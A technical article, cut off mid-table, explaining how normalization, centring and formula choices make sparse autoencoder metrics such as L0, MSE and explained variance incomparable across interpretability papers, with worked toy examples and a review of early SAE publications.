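# Activation normalization and the comparability of sparse autoencoder metrics

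## Sparse autoencoders and the numbers reported about them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal states of a larger one, usually a language model. It approximates each state as a sum of a few learned directions, which researchers hope people can interpret one at a time. Researchers judge SAEs mainly by how closely the sum matches the original state and how few directions it uses. Whether the resulting numbers can be compared across papers depends on choices about scaling, formulas, baselines and tokens that many papers leave out.

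### From activations to latents

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a list of numbers for each token at each layer. The list for one token at one place in the network is called an activation. Activations at most places have 768 entries in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use, and 4,096 in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Much of the work on sparse autoencoders concerns the residual stream, a running vector that each layer takes its input from and adds its output to.

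Single entries of an activation seldom have a clear meaning. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, call this polysemanticity, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated things. The likely cause is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, a combination of neurons. If only a few features matter for any one token, its activation is roughly a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Nobody knows these directions in advance, and a sparse autoencoder is a way to learn them from the activations alone.

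The basic design has two parts. An encoder takes an activation x and computes a much longer list f:

f = ReLU(Wx + b)

W is a matrix and b a vector, both learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of f belongs to one latent, a unit of the autoencoder's hidden layer. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, prefer the word "latent" to "feature" because it keeps the learned unit apart from whatever concept the language model may be using; the two need not coincide. A decoder then turns f back into an approximation of the activation:

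x̂ = Df + c

Every column of D is the direction of one latent. The reconstruction x̂ is therefore the sum of the active latents' directions, each multiplied by its entry in f, plus a fixed offset c. Training adjusts W, b, D and c to minimise, on average over a very large number of tokens,

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the entries of f (all nonnegative) multiplied by a number λ that the researcher picks. With λ at zero, the network could use thousands of latents for every token. A higher λ pushes more latents to exactly zero but makes the reconstruction worse.

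*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the standard form, with the further condition that the columns of D keep a fixed length. Without that condition, the network could halve every entry of f and double every column of D, which would halve the penalty and leave the reconstruction unchanged.

Later designs control sparsity differently. A TopK autoencoder keeps the K largest entries of f for each token and sets the rest to zero. A BatchTopK autoencoder applies the same rule across a whole batch of tokens, so tokens use K latents on average, but a single token may use more or fewer. A JumpReLU autoencoder learns a threshold for each latent and zeroes any entry below it. Lieberum and colleagues trained the more than 400 JumpReLU autoencoders in the main Gemma Scope release with a penalty on the number of active latents, whereas the basic design penalises the sum of their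 values.

### What papers report

There is no list of a language model's true features to check a sparse autoencoder against. Lieberum and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the field had no consensus on a reliable measure of quality. Papers instead report quantities that anyone with the model and the autoencoder can compute.

The simplest metric is L0, the average number of latents active per token. Karvonen and colleagues treat 20 to 200 as typical, though some of their own autoencoders have an L0 of up to about 1,000. L0 is a count and has no unit, so it is the least troublesome of the metrics. It is still an average over a particular set of tokens, which for Gemma Scope was about two million tokens, excluding the special markers for padding and for the start and end of a text.

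The raw measure of reconstruction error is the mean squared error (MSE), the average of ‖x − x̂‖², which some code also divides by the number of entries in x. The relative measure, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), divides the MSE by the MSE of predicting the average activation for every token. FVU is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for one no better than that baseline. Many papers report 1 − FVU as explained variance, though other formulas also go by that name.

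Even a relative error depends heavily on what the activations are like. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied models in which a few enormous values, often at particular tokens, put nearly all of the variance along a single direction. Their autoencoders for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. The autoencoders reproduced the dominant direction almost perfectly, and because that direction accounted for nearly all of the total variance, the 99.96% figure reflected little else.

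The choice of tokens can have as large an effect. Delisle and Tan found that leaving out the first position of each text lowered the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but left it at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Whether a paper counts or skips first tokens therefore greatly changes the variance it divides by when the model is Llama, but barely changes it when the model is Qwen. Readers can't tell which case applies from the papers' reported percentages alone.

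The last kind of number measures how reconstruction errors affect the language model's predictions. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its cross-entropy loss is low when the token that follows had a high probability. To test an autoencoder, researchers run the model on ordinary text, replace the activations at one place with their reconstructions, and measure how much the loss rises. Lieberum and colleagues call this rise delta LM loss and use it as their primary measure of fidelity, with FVU second. Delisle and Tan call it splice cost. Karvonen and colleagues convert it into a score called loss recovered, which compares the rise with the increase caused by deleting the activation altogether.

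Across the places in Gemma 2 that Gemma Scope covers, the error in the reconstructed activations (FVU) was roughly comparable, but the model's prediction loss consistently rose more for the residual stream than for the outputs of single attention or feed-forward layers. Lieberum and colleagues conjecture that this is because later layers receive everything computed so far through the residual stream, whereas one layer's output is a small addition to it. If they are right, the same FVU at two places in one model can correspond to quite different effects on the model's behaviour.

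### Activations have no natural unit

Raw squared error is measured in squared activation units, and those units are arbitrary. The norm of an activation (its length as a vector) varies between models and changes a great deal across the layers of a single model.

*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) reports the average norm of the residual stream in Google's Gemma-2-27B, measured on the tokens of the stories used in that study. The norm grows about 46-fold over the model's 46 layers. The last two columns below, calculated from those norms, show the squared error of a reconstruction that misses an activation of average norm by a tenth of that norm, first in total and then divided by the model's 4,608 dimensions.

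| Layer | Average norm | Squared error of a 10% miss | The same, per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 940 | 8,800 | 1.9 |
| 12 | 3,300 | 109,000 | 24 |
| 31 | 19,400 | 3.8 million | 820 |
| last | 42,900 | 18.4 million | 4,000 |

Reconstruction quality is the same in every row. A reader who saw the figures 1.9 and 18.4 million in two papers, both labeled "MSE", could easily conclude that the first autoencoder reconstructs activations well and the second does so badly.

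Residual stream norms commonly grow with depth, but the pattern varies between models. Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, measured an increase of about 4.5% per layer in GPT2-XL between layers 5 and 41, which compounds to nearly a factor of five. The growth was faster than exponential in GPT-2 small, and the norm fell over part of the network in some EleutherAI models. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) reports that the norm in the Qwen3 family stays fairly stable for three quarters of the layers and then rises sharply. Even in Gemma-2-27B, the norm falls once, from 29,200 to 25,100 between layers 42 and 43.

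Heimersheim and Turner favour an explanation based on layer normalization. Each attention or feed-forward layer in these models works on a copy of the residual stream that has been rescaled to a standard size. To remove old information, a layer would have to write its exact negative, which is hard without access to the rescaling factor. It is easier to write new information at a slightly larger scale, so that the old information shrinks in proportion after rescaling. They found some support for this in the weights of GPT2-XL. When they fed random inputs of a standard size into its feed-forward layers, the outputs still grew with depth at the observed rate, at least from layer 30 to layer 43, so part of the growth is built into the weights. They did not claim to understand the whole mechanism. If a layer reads only the rescaled copy, the absolute length of the residual stream vector carries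 very little meaning of its own.

Width does not explain the differences between models either. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, compared three models whose activations all have 4,096 entries. At matched depths, the average norm in GPT-J 6B and Pythia 6.9B was 4.8 to 20.1 times that in Llama 3.1 8B. Between the first and last of the five layers they sampled, the average norm grew 3.1-fold in GPT-J, 3.7-fold in Pythia and 8.8-fold in Llama. They measured only at the final equals sign of arithmetic prompts. Ordinary text might give different factors, but such a large gap between models is unlikely to vanish.

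Within one layer of GPT-2, most tokens have activations of similar size, but the first token of a prompt and the markers that separate texts have much larger ones. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024) describes replacing the model's rescaling factors with constants, which required a separate constant for those tokens.

Activation scale affects training as well as reporting. As activation norms grow, the squared error in the loss grows faster than the L1 penalty, so the same λ sets a different balance between reconstruction and sparsity at each layer. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) first trained autoencoders on raw activations from Gemma-2-2B. Training was stable in the shallow layers and increasingly unstable in the deeper ones, until the researchers divided the activations by their overall standard deviation. Lieberum and colleagues likewise divided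 by a constant before training, because raw norms can vary over several orders of magnitude. This step is sensible, but the researcher chooses the constant, and any error measured before the activations are scaled back depends on that choice.

### The sparsity–fidelity curve

An autoencoder that is allowed to activate more latents per input generally reconstructs better, so a reconstruction error means little without the corresponding L0, and L0 alone means even less. Karvonen and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an autoencoder with unlimited latents could reconstruct every activation perfectly with an L0 of 1 by giving each activation its own latent, but would explain nothing.

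Researchers therefore fix the number of latents, train several autoencoders at different levels of sparsity, and plot fidelity against L0 to get the sparsity–fidelity curve. One design beats another if its curve shows less error at the same L0, preferably over the whole range. Karvonen and colleagues advise training new methods and comparable baselines across L0 values from 20 to 200, since many other measures of quality also shift with sparsity and comparing a single pair of autoencoders can mislead. They add that a better curve is necessary but not sufficient, because small gains on it did not reliably bring gains on more practical tasks in their tests.

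When one team trains all the autoencoders and scores them with the same code, its own conventions have little effect on the ranking, because they apply to every autoencoder. Retraining every baseline is not always practical, however. Gemma Scope took more than a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3 and required storing about 20 pebibytes of activations. Few groups can repeat work on that scale to get a baseline, and the obvious substitute is to copy the published figures.

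A copied point is only useful if both of its coordinates are defined the same way as those of the points around it. L0 has to be averaged over the same sort of tokens, and the error has to be in the same unit or relative to the same denominator. If either differs, the whole borrowed curve moves, and on the plot the change of definition looks like a better autoencoder. Two teams can compute different quantities from identical activations and label both "explained variance", so matching axis labels are not enough. Two published numbers have to describe the same quantity before they can be used to compare autoencoders.

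## How scaling, centring and averaging change each number

Four made-up activations with two entries each are enough to work through these choices by hand.

| Token | Activation x | Reconstruction x̂ | Squared error | Squared distance from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (11, 0) | (11, −0.5) | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | (9, 0) | (9, 0.5) | 0.25 | 1 |
| 3 | (10, 3) | (10, 2) | 1 | 9 |
| 4 | (10, −3) | (10, −2) | 1 | 9 |

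The average activation is (10, 0), and the activations lie far from zero but close to one another. Their average squared norm is 105, but their total variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is only 5. The autoencoder reconstructs the first entry exactly, so all its error is in the second.

### Squared error

The MSE is (0.25 + 0.25 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.625. Code that also divides by the number of entries in each activation, d, gives 0.3125. The two results differ by a factor of d, which is 2 here and would be 4,096 for Llama 3.1 8B.

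Dividing every activation and reconstruction by the same constant s makes every difference s times smaller and every squared difference s² times smaller. If s makes the average squared norm equal to 1, s is √105, or about 10.2, and the MSE falls to 0.625/105, or about 0.006. If s makes the average squared norm equal to d instead, the MSE is 0.012.

With 4,096 entries, those two targets give figures 4,096 times apart for the same autoencoder on the same text. But if the team with the larger target also averages its error over entries while the other team sums, that factor cancels and both teams report 0.006.

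### The sparsity coefficient has a hidden unit

Scaling the activations before training also changes which autoencoder comes out, because the two terms of the loss shrink at different rates. Let f and x̂ be the latents and the reconstruction in raw units. The decoder columns have a fixed length, so an activation s times smaller needs latents s times smaller. The loss on the scaled data is then

‖x − x̂‖²/s² + λ‖f‖₁/s = (1/s²) · (‖x − x̂‖² + λs‖f‖₁)

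The factor 1/s² multiplies the whole loss, so it doesn't change which parameters minimize it. The expression in brackets is the loss for raw activations with λ replaced by λs. A coefficient of 1 on activations scaled down tenfold is therefore equivalent to a coefficient of 10 on raw activations.

For a single latent whose decoder column has length 1, the best value f minimises (a − f)² + λf, where a is the distance from the decoder's offset to the activation, measured along that column. This gives f = a − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. The penalty therefore reduces every active latent by λ/2 and sets any latent for which a is below λ/2 to zero, so that latent doesn't count towards L0.

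In the four-activation example, the offset is at (10, 0) and four latents point right, left, up and down. On raw activations with λ = 1, the cut-off is 0.5. Tokens 1 and 2 are at distance 1 from the offset and tokens 3 and 4 are at distance 3, so each token has one active latent and L0 is 1. Dividing the activations by 10.2 reduces these distances to about 0.1 and 0.3. The cut-off is still 0.5, so no latent activates and L0 is 0. Recovering the original autoencoder requires a λ of about 0.1.

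By the same arithmetic, using one λ at every layer of a model should give a higher L0 where the activations are larger. *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders*, a post about autoencoders trained on all layers of GPT-2, reports that L0 was in the tens at some layers and in the hundreds at others, and tended to rise with the average norm of the layer's activations. This agrees with the derivation, though the post also reports that the fit was poor. Layers differ in more than their norms, so the result doesn't show how much of the variation in L0 comes from scale.

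The power of s that multiplies λ depends on the penalty. Lieberum and colleagues penalised the number of active latents, which stays the same when the latents shrink, so only the error term changes and λ acts like λs². The GPT-2 post uses a similar rule. Its redesigned autoencoder limits every latent to the range from 0 to 1, so the sum of the latents no longer grows with the activations. To compensate, it multiplies the penalty by the square of each layer's average norm. With that change, the post reports no statistically significant positive relation between norm and L0.

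For other penalties, the effect of scaling depends on how the code computes them. Decode Research's *Training SAEs*, a guide to a training library, lists a setting that replaces the L1 norm with, for example, an "L0.7" norm. If the code only sums the latents' values raised to the power 0.7, λ acts like λs^1.3. If it then raises that sum to the power 1/0.7, as the usual definition of a norm requires, λ acts like λs, as it does with the L1 norm.

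Averaging the error over entries can matter even more than scaling the activations:

‖x − x̂‖²/d + λ‖f‖₁ = (1/d) · (‖x − x̂‖² + λd‖f‖₁)

If the error is averaged over the activation's d entries but the penalty is summed over latents, λ acts like λd in the basic loss. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies an image model, averages the penalty over 8,192 latents and uses a coefficient of 0.01. If it also averages the error over entries, the equivalent coefficient in the basic loss is 0.01 × d/8,192, which is well below 0.01 whenever the autoencoder has many more latents than the activation has entries.

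| What the training code does | Coefficient with the same effect on raw activations and summed error |
|---|---|
| Divides activations by s | λs |
| Averages the error over d entries | λd |
| Does both | λsd |
| Averages the error over d entries and the penalty over m latents | λd/m |
| Divides activations by s and penalises the number of active latents | λs² |
| Divides the raw squared error by the total variance V | λV |

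With s = 10 and d = 4,096, a λ of 0.001 in the third row is equivalent to a λ of about 41. A published λ is therefore of little use unless the reader knows which row applies.

Dividing by the variance, as in the last row, makes the error term scale-free but leaves the L1 penalty in activation units, so the loss still depends on scale. At a layer with activations ten times larger, the penalty grows tenfold while the error term stays the same, so the bias is now towards a lower L0 at large norms. A loss that uses the unsquared distance ‖x − x̂‖ avoids this problem because both terms then shrink by the same factor s.

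TopK autoencoders have no sparsity coefficient to adjust. Multiplying every latent by the same positive number doesn't change which K are largest, so L0 stays at K and the best autoencoder is the same up to scale. Scaling can still affect training. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) note that the learning rate of the offset should in theory grow with the norm of the data, because the offset has to move further when activations are larger. In practice, they found that a very wide range of learning rates worked about equally well.

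JumpReLU training also uses a smoothing width, measured in activation units, to learn each threshold. If the width is too small, the thresholds don't train at all. Lieberum and colleagues settled on 0.001 for activations with an average squared norm of 1, which is equivalent to 0.001 times s for raw activations. Both this width and λ carry over more reliably between layers when every layer is scaled the same way.

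### Folding the constant into the weights

An autoencoder trained on scaled activations expects scaled activations. Folding removes that requirement. In training, the autoencoder computes

f = ReLU(Wx/s + b) and x̂/s = Df + c

Multiply both equations by s. A positive factor passes straight through ReLU, since ReLU(sz) = s · ReLU(z), which leaves

sf = ReLU(Wx + sb) and x̂ = D(sf) + sc

This is an autoencoder for raw activations with the same two matrices, W and D, and with both biases s times larger. Every latent's value is also s times larger, but the same latents are nonzero, so L0 is unchanged. The reconstruction in raw units is also unchanged, so putting it into the language model raises prediction loss by the same amount.

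A JumpReLU autoencoder's thresholds must also be multiplied by s. Lieberum and colleagues prepared the Gemma Scope weights for release this way. During training they had also subtracted the decoder's offset from each activation before encoding it, and folding in that step makes the new encoder bias s(b − Wc). Their derivation uses one symbol for the latents before and after folding, although the values differ by the factor s. Anyone who compares latent values or thresholds from the released weights with those from the training setup has to allow for this factor.

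Folding can also go the other way, by dividing W by s and multiplying D and c by s. The latents then keep their training values, and the decoder columns become s times longer. Scale can also be moved between a single latent and its decoder column. *Mechanistic Permutability* (2024) does this to move each latent's threshold into the weights before matching latents across layers. The autoencoder's output stays the same, but the lengths of the decoder columns now reflect how strongly the latents activate.

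The size of a latent's activation depends on convention, and so does any sum of latent activations. Two sums are comparable only if the decoder columns have the same length and the activations have the same scale. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) restores a standard form at the end by folding the mean and standard deviation of the training data into the weights, scaling each decoder column back to length 1, and adjusting the encoder so that the output doesn't change.

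L0 has no unit, but it is only meaningful if the autoencoder receives activations at the scale it was built for. In the four-latent autoencoder, the encoder for raw activations computes x₁ − 10.5 for the latent that points right, 9.5 − x₁ for left, x₂ − 0.5 for up and −x₂ − 0.5 for down, and sets negative results to zero. Doubling the activations turns token 3 into (20, 6), which activates both "right" and "up", and token 4 also activates two latents. L0 rises from 1 to 1.5, although the weights are unchanged.

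This mistake is easy to make with an unfolded autoencoder, because the constant has to be kept with the weights. The library published by OpenMOSS, an open-source AI research group, stores the dataset's average activation norm in the model and uses it only when the configuration is set to "dataset-wise". Someone who copies the weights into other code without that number will get an L0 and a reconstruction error that don't describe the autoencoder the original team trained.

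Gemma Scope reports a milder case with a real model. Lieberum and colleagues applied autoencoders trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B to the instruction-tuned version, and tried rescaling the tuned model's activations to match the average norm of the base model's. Rescaling lowered L0 for individual autoencoders but made the overall sparsity–fidelity curve very slightly worse, so it mostly moved each autoencoder to a different point on nearly the same curve.

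### Normalizing each token separately

Dataset-wide scaling uses the same factor s for every token, so it preserves the relative sizes of the activations. Per-token normalization divides each activation by its own norm, which changes their relative sizes.

Scaling tokens 1 and 2 to length 1 turns both (11, 0) and (9, 0) into (1, 0), so no autoencoder can tell them apart. Tokens 3 and 4 become roughly (0.96, 0.29) and (0.96, −0.29). The first entry's share of the total variance falls from 10% in the raw data to about 1% after normalization, so explained variance computed on the normalized activations mostly measures how well the autoencoder reconstructs the second entry.

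Normalization also changes how much each token contributes to the total error. A token with ten times the norm of another and the same relative error contributes 100 times as much to raw squared error, but the same amount after per-token normalization. Gao and colleagues trained on normalized activations partly for this reason, and they believe that one of the main effects is to reduce the weight of the very large activations at the start of each text. They also argue that normalized activations are closer to what the language model's own layers take as input.

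Dividing each activation by its own length can't be folded into the autoencoder's weights, because the divisor changes with every token. To put a reconstruction back into the language model at its proper size, the code has to multiply it by the length of the original activation. The autoencoder therefore gets each token's length without using a latent to encode it. An autoencoder for raw activations has to encode length along with everything else, so the two perform different tasks even at the same L0.

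The target length matters, as it does for dataset-wide scaling. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) gives every activation norm √d and defines MSE as a sum over entries. An error of one tenth of the squared norm is then 51.2 for Pythia 70M, whose activations have 512 entries, and 409.6 for Llama 3.1 8B. With the unit norm that Gao and colleagues use, it is 0.1 for both models.

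### Two kinds of centring

Centring can mean two quite different operations, either subtracting the average activation over the dataset, which is a vector, or subtracting from each activation the average of its own entries, which is a single number.

Subtracting the dataset average from the four activations moves them to (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 3) and (0, −3) and leaves the differences between them unchanged. An autoencoder can absorb this shift into its biases, just as it can absorb a scaling constant. For a mean μ, the encoder bias becomes b − Wμ and the decoder's offset becomes c + μ. L0 and the MSE stay the same.

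Centring does affect any scaling that comes afterwards. To reach an average squared norm of 1, the activations must be divided by √105 without centring, but by √5 after centring. The MSE is 0.006 in the first case and 0.125 in the second, and the effective sparsity coefficient differs by a factor of about 4.6. "We normalized activations to unit mean squared norm" is therefore an incomplete description unless the paper also states whether the mean was subtracted first.

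Subtracting the mean of each activation's entries from those entries turns (11, 0) into (5.5, −5.5) and (10, −3) into (6.5, −6.5). All four activations end up on one line, half the total variance disappears, and the average activation is (5, −5), still far from zero. The loss is this large because each activation has only two entries. The operation removes only the direction in which all entries rise and fall together, and a typical language model has hundreds or thousands of directions.

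The deletion does not affect the layers of GPT-2, because the model uses layer normalization, which performs the same subtraction on each layer's input. Gemma 2 uses RMSNorm, a simpler version that only rescales, so the deleted direction may carry something the model uses. The loading code that Lieberum and colleagues provide turns off the corresponding simplification of the weights, with a comment that the simplification is valid only for models with layer normalization.

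Gao and colleagues subtract from each activation the mean of its entries and scale the result to length 1 before running the autoencoder and computing errors. Their reported FVU is therefore for the normalized dataset, and it can't be converted into the FVU of the raw activations without data on the individual tokens.

### Five formulas for explained variance

Dividing by a baseline removes the unit, so all five formulas below give the same result whatever constant s the researcher divides the activations by. They also give the same result whether the code sums or averages over entries, as long as it treats the numerator and the denominator alike. The aircraft study gives this independence from scale as its reason for preferring explained variance to MSE. It had centred its activations without scaling them, so the size of the error depended on the scale of the data.

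The formulas still give different values. In the table, μ is the average activation and explained variance is one minus the ratio shown. The last column adds (1, 0) to every reconstruction, the kind of constant error that comes from subtracting a slightly wrong mean.

| Version | Unexplained part | Explained variance | With the constant error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncentred | average of ‖x − x̂‖² ÷ average of ‖x‖² | 99.4% | 98.5% |
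| Ratio of averages | average of ‖x − x̂‖² ÷ average of ‖x − μ‖² | 87.5% | 67.5% |
| Average of ratios | average of (‖x − x̂‖² ÷ ‖x − μ‖²) | 81.9% | 26.4% |
| Per-dimension average | ratio of averages for each entry, then averaged over entries | 93.1% | −6.9% |
| Variance of the residual | total variance of x − x̂ ÷ total variance of x | 87.5% | 87.5% |

The uncentred version compares the error with the activations' distance from zero. That distance includes the mean, which a fixed offset can reproduce without any latents. In the example, predicting (10, 0) for every token scores 95.2% on the uncentred formula and 0% on the other four. The example reconstruction scores 99.4% on the uncentred formula, and its unexplained part, 0.625/105 = 0.006, is exactly the MSE after scaling to unit mean squared norm. An MSE on that scale is therefore already a relative error, measured against the lenient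 baseline of predicting zero. Subtracting μ from both activations and reconstructions first turns the uncentred formula into the ratio of averages, and the score drops from 99.4% to 87.5%.

The ratio of averages is the ordinary statistical definition, extended from numbers to vectors. It weights tokens by their squared distance from the mean, so a token 100 times further away has 10,000 times the weight. A few enormous activations could therefore produce the 99.96% that Delisle and Tan reported for Qwen.

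The average of ratios gives every token the same weight. The four tokens have ratios of 0.25, 0.25, 0.11 and 0.11, which average 0.181. Weighting the ratios by squared distance from the mean lowers the average to 0.125, because this autoencoder reconstructs the tokens far from the mean relatively well. The two formulas agree when relative error is uncorrelated with distance from the mean. The distinction became more widely known when a researcher's figures didn't match those of a shared benchmark.

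Equal weighting keeps huge activations from dominating the average of ratios, but it lets activations near the mean distort it, because their denominators are close to zero. If we add two tokens at (10.1, 0) and (9.9, 0), and the autoencoder misses each by 0.5 in the second entry, the ratio of averages falls from 87.5% to 85.0%. The average of ratios falls from 81.9% to about −745%, because each new token contributes a ratio of 25. A collapse this large is unlikely in a real model, where activations have far more entries and rarely fall so close to the mean, but the formula allows it.

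Batching can mix these two formulas. Suppose code computes a ratio of averages within each batch, using the overall mean throughout, and then averages the results across batches. If tokens 1 and 2 form one batch and tokens 3 and 4 the other, the result is 81.9%. If tokens 1 and 3 form one batch and tokens 2 and 4 the other, it is 87.5%. Large, well-shuffled batches give a result close to the ratio of averages. Gao and colleagues avoided the issue in training by computing the normalizing constant for their main error once, at the start.

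The per-dimension average is high here because the autoencoder reproduces the first entry perfectly, and that entry gets half the weight despite holding only a tenth of the variance. The per-dimension average is also the only one of the five formulas that depends on the choice of axes. Rotating the activations and reconstructions by 45 degrees lowers it from 93.1% to 87.5% and leaves the other four unchanged. If each entry is divided by its own standard deviation before training, the ratio of averages on the standardized data equals the per-dimension average.

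Chaudhry and colleagues define explained variance through the variance of the residual x − x̂. Variance ignores a constant, so this formula can't register an error that is the same for every token. The average squared error splits exactly into two parts:

average of ‖x − x̂‖² = total variance of (x − x̂) + ‖average of (x − x̂)‖²

With the constant error, that is 0.625 + 1 = 1.625. The ratio of averages includes both terms and falls by 1/5, or 20 percentage points, while the residual version includes only the 0.625.

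The two versions are often nearly equal, because training adjusts the decoder's offset to minimise squared error, and in the basic design the minimum is where the average residual is zero. They differ when someone applies the autoencoder to different text or to a fine-tuned model, or when the evaluation code fails to add back a mean. In such cases a constant error can noticeably worsen the language model's predictions, and the residual version would not reflect it.

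### Which numbers survive which change

The first three changes below assume a fixed autoencoder whose biases and thresholds have been correctly adjusted, so its reconstructions in raw units stay the same. Retraining on scaled activations with an unchanged λ produces a different autoencoder, and any number in the table can change. Per-token normalization always requires retraining, so "changes" in that column covers the effects of both the new data and the new autoencoder. The exception is a TopK autoencoder's L0, which K fixes in advance.

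| Reported number | Divide all activations by s | Average over d entries instead of summing | Subtract the dataset mean | Normalize each token | Add a constant error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | same | same | same | changes | same |
| Sum of latent activations, decoder columns of fixed length | ÷ s | same | same | changes | same |
| MSE | ÷ s² | ÷ d | same | changes | changes |
| Explained variance, uncentred | same | same | changes | changes | changes |
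| Explained variance, ratio of averages | same | same | same | changes | changes |
| Explained variance, average of ratios | same | same | same | changes | changes |
| Explained variance, per-dimension average | same | same | same | changes | changes |
| Explained variance, variance of the residual | same | same | same | changes | same |
| Rise in the language model's prediction loss | same | same | same | changes | changes |

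## 2023 to early 2024: the first papers and a failed attempt to match their kind of numbers

Two papers released within weeks of each other in autumn 2023 brought sparse autoencoders to wide attention. One plotted unexplained variance and the other reported recovered loss, and they studied different parts of different models. A few months later, two researchers scored the same trained autoencoders with separate code. Their sparsity figures agreed, but most of their other metrics did not.

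### What the first papers measured

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) worked mainly on the residual stream of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small EleutherAI models with 512 and 1,024 entries per activation. Most of their evidence concerned interpretability. GPT-4 described what each latent responded to, GPT-3.5 used the description to predict the latent's activity on other text, and the correlation between predicted and actual activity was the latent's interpretability score. They reported reconstruction quality mostly in an appendix, in two plots of the proportion of unexplained variance against sparsity.

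Neither plot comes with a formula for unexplained variance. One covers a feed-forward layer instead of the residual stream, and the other's caption doesn't specify a layer. The training appendix lists the optimiser, the learning rate and the data (5 to 50 million activations from the Pile, a large public collection of text), but doesn't mention any rescaling of the activations or a text length. Presumably the autoencoders were trained on raw activations. Anyone reproducing a point on the curve has to guess the missing details or look for them in the released code.

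The missing formula matters more for this design than for most later ones, because its decoder has no offset. The autoencoder has to use latents to reproduce the average activation, and those latents count towards L0 wherever they fire. Reproducing the average raises the score on an uncentred formula, whereas a centred formula compares the autoencoder's error with the error from always predicting the average, so an autoencoder that hasn't yet learned the average can score far below zero. In the four-activation example, a reconstruction of all zeros scores 0% on the uncentred formula and −2,000% on the ratio of averages.

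Cunningham and colleagues also gave one figure for the effect on the language model. Replacing the residual stream at layer 2 of Pythia-70M with its reconstruction raised perplexity on the Pile from 25 to 40. Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction loss, so the loss rose by ln(40/25), or 0.47. They gave no L0 with this figure, so it cannot be plotted on a sparsity–fidelity curve.

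*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) decomposed the activations of the 512 feed-forward neurons in a one-layer transformer. *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, a post from Cunningham's team, lists where the activations were taken from as a primary difference between the two projects. The Anthropic team recorded them after the ReLU, where none are negative. Their mean can't be near zero unless the activations themselves are, so any relative error computed there depends on whether the mean is subtracted.

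The Anthropic team's autoencoder learned a single bias vector, subtracted it from each input and added it back to the output. The team initialized this vector at the geometric median of the data, the point with the smallest average distance to the activations. They did not subtract a precomputed mean, and they described no rescaling.

Bricken and colleagues mainly reported the share of loss recovered. An autoencoder with 4,096 latents recovered 79% of the loss reduction that the feed-forward layer provides, and one with 131,072 latents recovered 94.5%. Both figures use zero ablation as the baseline, which they considered lenient. They did not report the losses behind these percentages. If deleting the layer raised the loss by 0.5, the missing 21% would be about 0.1, and if it raised the loss by 2, about 0.4. The 79% therefore cannot be compared with Cunningham's 0.47, even setting aside the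 difference in models.

The appendix defines squared error in two conflicting ways, and the meaning of the sparsity coefficient depends on which one is used. The formula sums the squared errors over the entries of an activation, but the sentence below it describes the MSE as a mean over entries. The autoencoder with 131,072 latents had a coefficient of 0.004. That is already the coefficient of the basic loss if the errors are summed, but the equivalent is 0.004 × 512, or about 2, if they are averaged.

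Bricken and colleagues first looked for a metric based on the total information in the autoencoder and the data. But runs with hundreds of active latents per token and low error could score better on it than sparser runs, and it didn't generally track how interpretable the latents seemed. They didn't claim to have a good metric, and instead relied on inspecting latents by hand, counting how often each one fired, checking that the MSE was low, and testing on toy models with known features.

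Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic, soon afterwards trained an autoencoder on the feed-forward layer of an open-source one-layer model and found that the core results seemed to replicate. In the summary that Bricken and colleagues published with their paper, he based this conclusion on the share of latents he could interpret, and he didn't give a reconstruction score or describe any preprocessing. His longer post, *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, included training code and the weights of some trained autoencoders, so other people could compute scores themselves.

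Nanda's model used GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU whose output can be slightly negative, so even an identical error formula would have been applied to activations with a different distribution. He also found that more than half of the latents fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, and that on one input 95% of these rare latents fired together. That input would barely change an L0 averaged over many tokens.

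### The same weights, scored twice

In *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, published on 2 February 2024, Joseph Bloom released twelve autoencoders with 24,576 latents each, one for the residual stream at the input to each layer. He trained them on 300 million tokens of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, with the same sparsity coefficient, 0.00008, at every layer. He reported each autoencoder's explained variance, L0, sum of latent activations (L1), and share of latents that ever fired, along with the model's prediction loss when the reconstruction replaced the original activations.

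Samuel Marks, who had trained his own autoencoders on Pythia-70M, ran the post's autoencoders for layers 1 and 7 through his own evaluation code and shared the results in the comments. He later repeated the test on OpenWebText. The weights were the same in every case, so any difference in the results had to come from the measurement.

| Metric | Layer | Bloom | Marks, first run | Marks, OpenWebText |
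|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 1 | 14.7 | 17.5 | 15 |
| | 7 | 57.3 | 65.4 | 59.2 |
| Sum of latent activations | 1 | 41.0 | 44 | 40 |
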